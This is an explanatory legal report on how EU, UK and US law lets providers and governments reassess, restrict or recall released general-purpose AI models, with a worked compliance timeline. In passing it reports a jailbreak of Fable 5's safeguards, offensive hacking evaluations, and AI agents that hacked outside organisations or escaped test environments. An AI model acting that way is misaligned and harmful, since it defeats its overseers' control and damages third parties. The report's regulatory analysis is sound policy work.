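# Legal duties and government powers to reassess, restrict or recall general-purpose AI models in the EU, the UK and the US

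## What it means to reassess, restrict or recall an AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a trained program that can carry out many kinds of task, from translating a letter to finding faults in software, and that other companies can build into their own products. The large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are familiar examples. Before releasing a model, the developer usually tests what it can do, judges how dangerous that is and adds safeguards to match. That judgement can prove wrong if someone later finds that the model can do more than the tests showed, or that a safeguard fails against a trick nobody had tried. By then, people are using the model and businesses depend on it. This raises the legal questions of what the developer must do, and what a government can do about the model if the developer does too little.

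The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes rules written for AI models. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates online services and covers some chatbots. The US has no federal statute on reassessing, restricting or recalling AI models, but in June 2026 its government used export-control law to take two released models offline.

### Models, systems and the two routes to users

The AI Act's definition of general-purpose models, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into a variety of "downstream systems or applications". It applies regardless of how the developer sells the model. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

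An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are fixed by training, and the code to run them. Most people could not use a model on its own. Turning it into a product takes an interface, instructions, filters and often tools, such as a web browser or the ability to execute code. The resulting product is an AI system, which EU law regulates separately. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. AI agents now carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. The European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

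One model can underlie thousands of systems, and the company behind a system is often not the one that trained the model. Lawmakers therefore want to give the two companies different duties. But the boundary between model and system is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the problem to terms that were coined for early machine learning and fit today's language models badly.

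Two Anthropic products show the practical difficulty. In June 2026 the company launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Safeguards in Fable 5 divert queries on some topics to an older, weaker model, and Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5. A dangerous new capability discovered in the underlying model would therefore matter for both products, while a flaw in Fable 5's filters would be a problem only for Fable 5.

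How a model reaches its users matters at least as much for what follows. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications among the ways of placing a model on the market. These fall into two basic arrangements.

With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send in a request and get back an answer. The developer can add a filter overnight, close an account, refuse a country or switch the whole thing off. (Switching off may need several companies to act, since developers also sell hosted models through clouds such as Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's.)

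Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware. The developer does not see what users do with their copies. It can delete the file from its own site, but neither it nor a government can delete the copies already downloaded. Anyone who holds a copy can remove the filters around the model or train it further.

### Why a judgement made at release goes stale

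A pre-release test measures a model with one set of prompts and tools, one level of computing power, and the safeguards in place at the time. These conditions change after release, even if the model's weights never do.

The software around a model, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, controls what the model can see, which tools it can call and how it keeps track of a long task. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. A developer who had tested only with the neutral harness would have underestimated what customers could do with the model using the specialised one.

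Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of chosen examples, can also change a model. It can add a skill or make the model less likely to refuse certain requests. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model with open weights, but users of a hosted model can do so only to the extent that the developer offers the service.

Developers try to allow for such improvements in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades companies' published safety policies, quotes one company as preparing its test version to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. The study recommends that the company give more detail on how it does this. The company's promise also covers only the ecosystem at the time of release, which will have changed a year later.

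The best-measured cause of staleness is longer computation when a model is used. A language model works through a hard problem by producing text step by step, and testers count that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A cap on tokens therefore limits how long the model can work. Caps keep tests affordable, and for years they did little harm because older models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens.

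That changed around November 2025, at least for hacking tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that recent models could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none reached $60, so attackers would not need to be rich to use this capability.

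Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed more of a simulated cyberattack when it had a larger token budget. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, the model completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's test of a newer model on the same network, gave Opus 4.6's average as 16 steps with 100 million tokens. These averages come from separate write-ups, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. The direction is clear, because AISI saw gains of up to 59% from the same tenfold increase in budget across the models it tested, with no special skill needed from the operator.

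This partly holds outside hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with far more tokens than published tests normally allow. On FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many disciplines, the gain over the usual budget was 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark also barely changed.

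Results varied widely between models around those averages (the FrontierMath figure has a margin of 11 points either way, on only 12 problems). The set-up was also generous, since a model got credit if any one of its many submissions was correct. In half the runs, the testers also told the model whether each attempt had succeeded, which a real user often cannot do. Without that help, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 8.3 points. Still, the newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so tests with a fixed cap may miss more of what models can do as they improve. A provider that reassesses a model by repeating its release-time test under the same cap could miss the change entirely.

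In another set of tests, AISI deliberately kept a low limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the latest models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate the measure it wanted. AISI acknowledged that the limit understates what models can do, so regulators and other readers should treat such scores as minimum estimates.

Finally, people find ways past safeguards. A technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block is called a jailbreak. Anthropic's own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Researchers at Amazon still found a way round them. How much that mattered is disputed, since Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same software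 flaws. But the safeguards had a gap regardless of the model's capability, which is a different kind of error from the Opus 4.6 case, where the estimate of capability was too low for some uses. A sensible reassessment has to check for both kinds of error.

### The ladder of responses

When new evidence about a released model emerges, the mildest response is to reassess the model, which means testing it again and deciding whether the judgement made at release still holds. Reassessment alone changes nothing for users, and it may turn out that no change is needed.

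Mitigation means leaving the model available but making it less dangerous, by adding a filter, watching accounts more closely or retraining. Anthropic eventually did this with Fable 5 by training a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Mitigation usually has drawbacks, and this filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

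Restricting a model means limiting who may obtain or use it, where, or with which functions. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos 5 from launch.

The last two steps borrow their names from product safety. If a toaster catches fire, withdrawal clears it from the shops and recall gets it back out of people's kitchens. For a model, withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means taking back, taking out of service or disabling what users already have. (The AI Act defines both words for AI systems but not for models.)

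Unlike toaster buyers, users of a hosted model hold no copy, so switching the model off ends both supply and use. Withdrawal differs from recall only if the developer turns away new customers but continues to serve existing ones. With open weights, withdrawal is easy because the developer can delete the official download, but full recall is close to impossible because nobody has a list of the copies or a way to disable them.

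### Duties, powers and what they reach

A developer, which the AI Act calls a provider, must fulfil a duty without being asked. The main example is Article 55 of the Act, which applies to models with systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and it could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

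A power belongs to a public authority, which can choose not to use it. Under Article 93, the Commission "may" ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers, its "first tool of choice" (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

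The distinction between duties and powers matters because one can exist without the other. In the EU, the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers a year later. During that year, a provider that put a new model with systemic risk on the market without the required evaluation would have been breaking the law, but the AI Office could only have engaged with it informally (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Where a government has a power but developers have no duty to reassess or report, officials must learn of the problem some other way.

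Powers also differ in what they apply to. An order against a hosted model affects every product that runs on it, including products of companies that did nothing wrong. An order against a service affects only that product, so a chatbot can be removed from a country while the same weights keep running in other applications. But the authority only has to prove that the service broke the rules, without proving anything about the model. UK law works through services. US export controls apply to the transfer of technology abroad or to foreign nationals.

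The table below compares the four bodies of law. The UK row is based on the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces. The US federal row is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the state row uses California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 as an example. For the EU, Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the same maximum for every breach it lists.

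| | Who must reassess | Who can investigate | Who can order removal | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of models with systemic risk | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Commission, for the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK | Providers of regulated services | Ofcom | A court, on Ofcom's application, for the service | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |
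| US federal | No general duty | Commerce Department (exports); FTC (unfair or deceptive practices) | Commerce Department, for exports only | Civil, for export breaches: $300,000 (before inflation) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher |
| US states (California) | Large frontier developers, as their published frameworks provide | The state Attorney General | Nobody, under this act | $1 million per violation |

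## Deciding whether the EU rules cover a model, and from what moment

In the EU, only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must keep assessing their models after release. Whether a model belongs to that group depends on what it can do, how much computing power its training used, who last changed it and when it first reached the EU market.

### Is it a general-purpose model on the EU market?

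The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many different tasks and fit into many products, but this definition gives providers nothing to measure. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says this amount of computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset.

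Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the draft guidelines had put the figure at 10^22 and that the Commission concedes training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The figure is therefore only a starting point. A model that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather is not covered, however much compute its training took, and a smaller model can be covered if it is versatile enough.

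The model must also be on the EU market, meaning someone has supplied it there in the course of a commercial activity, for money or for free. A model can reach the EU market as part of a system that another company sells there. The original developer is then the model's provider, unless it had expressly excluded use in the EU, in which case the company selling the system takes on the provider's duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

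A company that uses a model only internally may still have placed it on the market. The European Commission takes that view at least where that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The second is for the European Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

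Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. The text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The threshold also counts only training compute, so it excludes the longer computation during use that made models better at AISI's hacking tasks.

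Providers may choose how to estimate their compute. One accepted method starts from the model's architecture. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 15 trillion tokens of training data (1.5 × 10^13):

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

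That is just below the threshold. But suppose a larger in-house model, with 300 billion parameters, wrote 2 trillion of those tokens. Providers have to include the compute they spent generating such synthetic data if the data is not publicly accessible. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter:

2 × 3 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24

The total is now 1.02 × 10^25, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The provider can leave out the compute used to train the larger model, and the compute used for failed experiments and evaluations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the guidelines allow an estimate to be off by 30% in either direction, which for this model gives a range of about 7.1 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider this close to the threshold can't tell from the estimate alone whether the model exceeds it, so notifying is safer.

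### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies have to book computing power well ahead, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data. The duty to notify can therefore arise months before there is a product.

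Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Benchmark results can support this argument, as can scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute. Safeguards generally don't help, because the European Commission assesses whether the model would present systemic risk without them. The provider must meet the full duties unless and until the Commission accepts the argument.

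Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the information behind the rebuttal was wrong or has materially changed. For example, a provider that won its exemption with modest benchmark scores would have to notify the Commission again if a better harness then showed that the model could do far more.

A model below the threshold is classed as presenting systemic risk only if the Commission designates it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission also says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

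The Commission doesn't expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations to notify it or follow the systemic-risk rules unless it has designated the model. If such a model turns out to be stronger than its developer thought, someone at the Commission or on the scientific panel has to notice. One could argue that Article 51 requires a provider to notify the Commission when it discovers that its model matches the most capable ones, whatever the compute, because the article is about capabilities and treats compute only as grounds for presuming them.

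Six months after a designation, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess it, giving objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 provides this procedure only for models that the Commission has designated. A provider whose model crossed the compute threshold is supposed to argue against classification when it notifies the Commission, although the Commission says it may consider later information. Models may well leave the systemic-risk category as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the group may change with the state of the art and as society adapts. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

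### When an updated model is still the same model

Developers keep training their models after release and often sell the result under a new name. The European Commission treats all development after the large pre-training run, by the same provider or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. It says it chose this rule for legal certainty, because nobody has yet found a good way to separate a minor change from a new model. The provider's own updates therefore never produce a new model, however much compute they use, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes in comparing the draft and final guidelines.

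This rule is fairly strict about reassessment. The duties run from the start of pre-training through every later modification, so a provider cannot leave an update unassessed by calling it a separate product. The rule also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how the law applies. Two products with different names may legally be one model, and the Commission acknowledges that determining this may require non-public details of the training.

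A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model above, that threshold would be 3.4 × 10^24 operations. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one without.

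The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet this test. A company whose modification does meet it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

The one-third test has a gap that matters for open-weight models, because fine-tuning that removes such a model's refusals uses far less than a third of the original compute. The figure is only indicative and doesn't create a safe harbour, so the Commission could still argue that the change significantly altered the model's systemic risk. The company that made the change would reply that it had stayed far below the Commission's own number.

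The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind courts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* describes them as non-binding but as the basis for the Commission's enforcement. The Commission has promised to review them regularly. Their web page is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no later version.

### Which dates apply

The duties already apply to any model that first reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Even then, they do not have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data where that is technically or economically infeasible, provided they justify this in their documentation.

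Because of the same-model rule, the extra time may also cover versions released after August 2025. If a version launched in late 2026 descends from a pre-training run that had already produced a model on the EU market before August 2025, it legally counts as the old model, and the European Commission accepts that the transitional period may still cover it. In theory, a provider could release a product with a new name and much better capabilities and have no enforceable duty for it under these rules until August 2027.

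The position is less clear if another company significantly changes an old model after August 2025. In *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), Clifford Chance concludes that the rules should apply to that company for the modified model, but expects questions about how this works in practice.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026, left the compute threshold and the procedures for notification and designation unchanged. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no marks. The Omnibus mostly concerns AI systems. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Help Net Security's *EU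 begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement against model providers still began on 2 August 2026.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that some of their models had hacked outside organisations during testing, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office has since sent both companies formal requests for information. Its legal authority to go further is disputed.

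Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who was a lead negotiator on the Act, see a gap in the law. They said in September that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected this. He told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the Act can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase" if the provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

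An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and then affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

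The Act's plainest wording supports the MEPs. Under Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Recital 25 repeats this for product-oriented testing. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. Article 2(1) covers model providers only if they place their models on the EU market.

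For AI systems, which normally include agents, Article 2(1) has a second trigger, "putting into service". The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines this as supplying a system for first use, or for the company's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. Escaping is very unlikely to be a system's intended purpose. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service. Article 2 does not mention loss of control or an effect on the EU market as grounds for applying the Act to a model.

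The duties themselves give the Commission a better argument, because some would make little sense if they began only at release. A provider has to notify the Commission during training, or even before it. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its placing on the market or use. In its guidelines, the Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. It told Joana Soares that the obligations last from then until the model is retired (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

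But a duty to act before release doesn't prove that the Act covers every unreleased model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) separates the question of which models the Act covers from what providers of covered models must do before deploying them publicly. The two can be reconciled through Recital 97, which exempts models used solely for research, development and prototyping, but "without prejudice" to the duty to comply once such a model reaches the market (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models*, 2024). On this reading, a company that later releases its model in the EU may have to answer for how it handled the risks during development, while a company that abandons the model would not. When a model escapes, its developer may not yet have decided whether to release or abandon it.

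The Commission has a much stronger argument than the virus comparison if the model under test is related to one already on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it doesn't cover tests on a released model. Under the same-model rule, it doesn't cover tests on an unreleased version from the same pre-training run either, because the Commission regards the two as one model. This argument depends on the training history of each model and on a court accepting the guidelines.

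The Commission might also rely on its view that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if that use affects the rights of people in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the OpenAI incident affected customers there. But the Act defines placing on the market as a first supply in the course of a commercial activity, and a test that goes wrong does not supply the model to anyone.

The MEPs' claim is therefore too broad, but it probably holds for a model that comes from a new pre-training run and that its developer has not released or otherwise used. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not yet agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model before its release. Some of those powers would have little effect at that stage, because the Commission can't withdraw a model that isn't on the market.

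## Reassessing a released model under Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, as reproduced on rgpd.com, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Article 55(1)(b) also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use.

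According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must also keep its technical documentation up to date, including the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must likewise update the information it gives to companies that build systems on the model, so that they understand what the model can and can't do. Open-source models are normally exempt from both duties unless they carry systemic risk.

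None of these provisions sets an interval or a deadline for testing a model again. People often use the word "continuously" to describe the duty. It appears in the opening recital of the Code of Practice, which cites recitals 114 and 115 of the Act, but not in Article 55(1)(a) or (b). Recitals explain why lawmakers adopted a rule and help courts interpret it, but they can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

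A provider could therefore argue that one proper evaluation before release is enough. That argument is weak, because Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use, and a provider can observe most of that use only after release. Documentation would also be hard to call up to date if it rested on test results that the provider knew to be wrong. But if the Commission won this dispute, it would establish only that the provider must reassess at some point. The articles don't specify how soon, after what event or with which tests, so providers and the AI Office turn to the Code for those details.

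### The framework and its yearly review

Independent experts drafted the Code as a voluntary tool, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. One of its three chapters, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), covers systemic risk. It sets out a procedure, with documents and deadlines, for meeting the brief requirements of Article 55, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

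A company that signs the chapter must first write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages its models' risks. The framework describes how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each level of capability, who is responsible and when it will retest. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

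The company must review the framework at least every 12 months, starting from the model's release. It must review it sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is no longer following it. Such grounds include a change in how the company develops models that could make their risks unacceptable, or a serious incident or near miss that suggests that their risks are unacceptable. A material change in a model's risks also counts, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has gained capabilities.

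In the review, the company checks whether its procedures suit its models, now and as it expects to develop and sell them over the next 12 months. It must also record each departure from the framework and the reason for it. If it finds it may depart from the framework again, it must write a plan to fix the problem. Any update to the framework needs a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date.

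### Light tests, monitoring and outside evaluators

Between full assessments, the company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the chapter's strict testing standards. The company chooses the trigger points for these evaluations and must describe and justify them in its framework. A trigger point can depend on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it answers), or affordances (what a model's setting allows it to do, such as use the tools connected to it).

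For example, a company could rerun an automated hacking test every three months and whenever it raises the token limit for customers. A trigger tied to inference compute would be especially useful because AISI's results improved so much with larger token budgets. But the European Commission's text lists this trigger only as an example, so a company can choose others.

The company must also monitor the model from release until it retires the model from the market. It must gather information on the model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects, but the chapter gives only examples of how. These include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. If the company runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. In July 2026, the AI Office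 explained to signatories how analysing usage after release can complement testing before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely more on public sources.

Independent evaluators can also find what the company missed. The chapter requires the company to give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and, where available, to its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). They must also get the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the request.

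The company chooses the evaluators using criteria that it must publish. It may not train its models on their tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data and not threatening anyone with their findings. It can delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days after learning of it, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

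These protections matter because companies' ordinary terms of service can deter independent testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Six had terms that restricted benchmarking, or banned some competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. Researchers whom a company hasn't accepted as evaluators may still face such terms.

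### What triggers a full reassessment

At release, the company gives the AI Office a Model Report, in which it justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report also has to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must carry out a full reassessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The European Commission's text gives these examples:

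- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- The way people use the model or build it into systems has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
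- New developments materially undermine the earlier tests, bring much better testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

A company may have to reassess a released model even if the model has not changed, for example after a near miss at a competitor with a similar model or after a paper presents a better test.

A full reassessment starts with identifying the systemic risks. The company must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company then analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

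The testing standards for a full reassessment address the weakness of repeating a release-time test under the same token cap. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and test with scaffolding and tools that match those customers are expected to use. The chapter lists computing power during the test among the things to adapt. It also requires adequate time, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Independent external testers must also run tests, unless the company searches early and can't find qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risks.

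### Deadlines for the updated Model Report

The deadline depends on what prompts the update. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full reassessment and the updated report before it releases the change. If it discovers a problem in a model already on the market, it should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The chapter doesn't define a reasonable time.

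The company must give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it internally, with redactions only where national security law requires them. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then supply an interim report without delay. That report must give the company's reasons for proceeding and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The chapter grants this extension "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", so a company that has only discovered a problem may not be entitled to it.

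A company must also update the report at least every six months for a model that is among its most capable on the market, and this requires a full reassessment too. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

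A company can't rely on the first exception just because it hasn't changed the model's weights. The chapter treats access to tools and computing power as affordances, so a model with frozen weights may still need its six-monthly update. Once the company has better models on the market, an older one may no longer need six-monthly updates, even if it still has many users. The company then has to update that model's report only when it has grounds to.

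### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The chapter requires less work for a model that adds no material risk compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also have enough information about the reference model, which the chapter assumes if the company developed it. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

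To qualify for a given risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and have no known differences that could make it materially more dangerous. The company must also foresee no materially different way for that risk to cause harm. The comparison must include a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

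A qualifying model doesn't need external testing for the risk for which it qualifies, either at the full assessment or during monitoring. If it qualifies for every identified risk, it is also exempt from the six-monthly update. If the reference model loses its status as safe, the company has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. An error about a reference model can therefore force a company to reassess several models that relied on it.

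### A worked example: Model X

Model X is a hypothetical hosted model. Its provider has signed the Code and releases it in the EU on 1 March 2027 as one of its most capable models. In the Model Report, the provider accepts the risk of cyberattacks because the model solves no more than 40% of the tasks in a hacking test. The report lists a higher score as a condition that would undermine this reasoning.

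In June, another company publishes an agent tool that lets a model divide a long task among several copies of itself. On 1 July, four months after release, Model X's provider runs a light test with the tool, and the model solves 55% of the tasks. A condition listed in the report has occurred and the model's affordances have materially changed, so the provider must reassess the model and update the report.

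| Date | Event | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Last day to approve the framework, two weeks before release | Framework, due at the AI Office within five business days of approval |
| 1 March 2027 | Release in the EU | Model Report, with the 40% score as a stated assumption |
| 1 July 2027 | The light test gives 55%, and the provider becomes aware of the problem | Record of the test |
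| 2 to 29 July 2027 | Full tests with the tool, over 20 business days | Results from the provider and outside evaluators |
| 13 August 2027 | The provider approves the update (an assumed date) | Updated Model Report with changelog, version number and date |
| 20 August 2027 | Five business days after approval | Last day to give the AI Office the update |
| 20 February 2028 | Six months after that update | Next Model Report update, unless an exception applies |
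| 1 March 2028 | Twelve months after release | Latest date for the framework review |

The Code does not set the 13 August date. If the provider took longer, it would have to argue that the delay was reasonable, but the six-monthly rule would still require an updated report by 1 September. That rule would no longer apply if Model X were not among the provider's most capable models. The framework review may also come well before March 2028, because materially changed capabilities can be grounds for an early one.

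The dates would be different if the provider itself had launched the tool on 1 July. Under the chapter, a model with access to different tools is a different version of the same model, so adding the tool is probably a deliberate change. The provider would then have to complete the reassessment and the updated report before the launch. To allow 20 business days for testing, it would have to start by 3 June. The AI Office might see the report only after customers had the tool, because a provider that approved the update on 30 June would have until 7 July to submit it.

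Suppose instead that an independent evaluator had made the discovery and told the provider on 1 July. The provider could normally delay publication only until 12 August, which would give it a strong reason to finish its own work by then.

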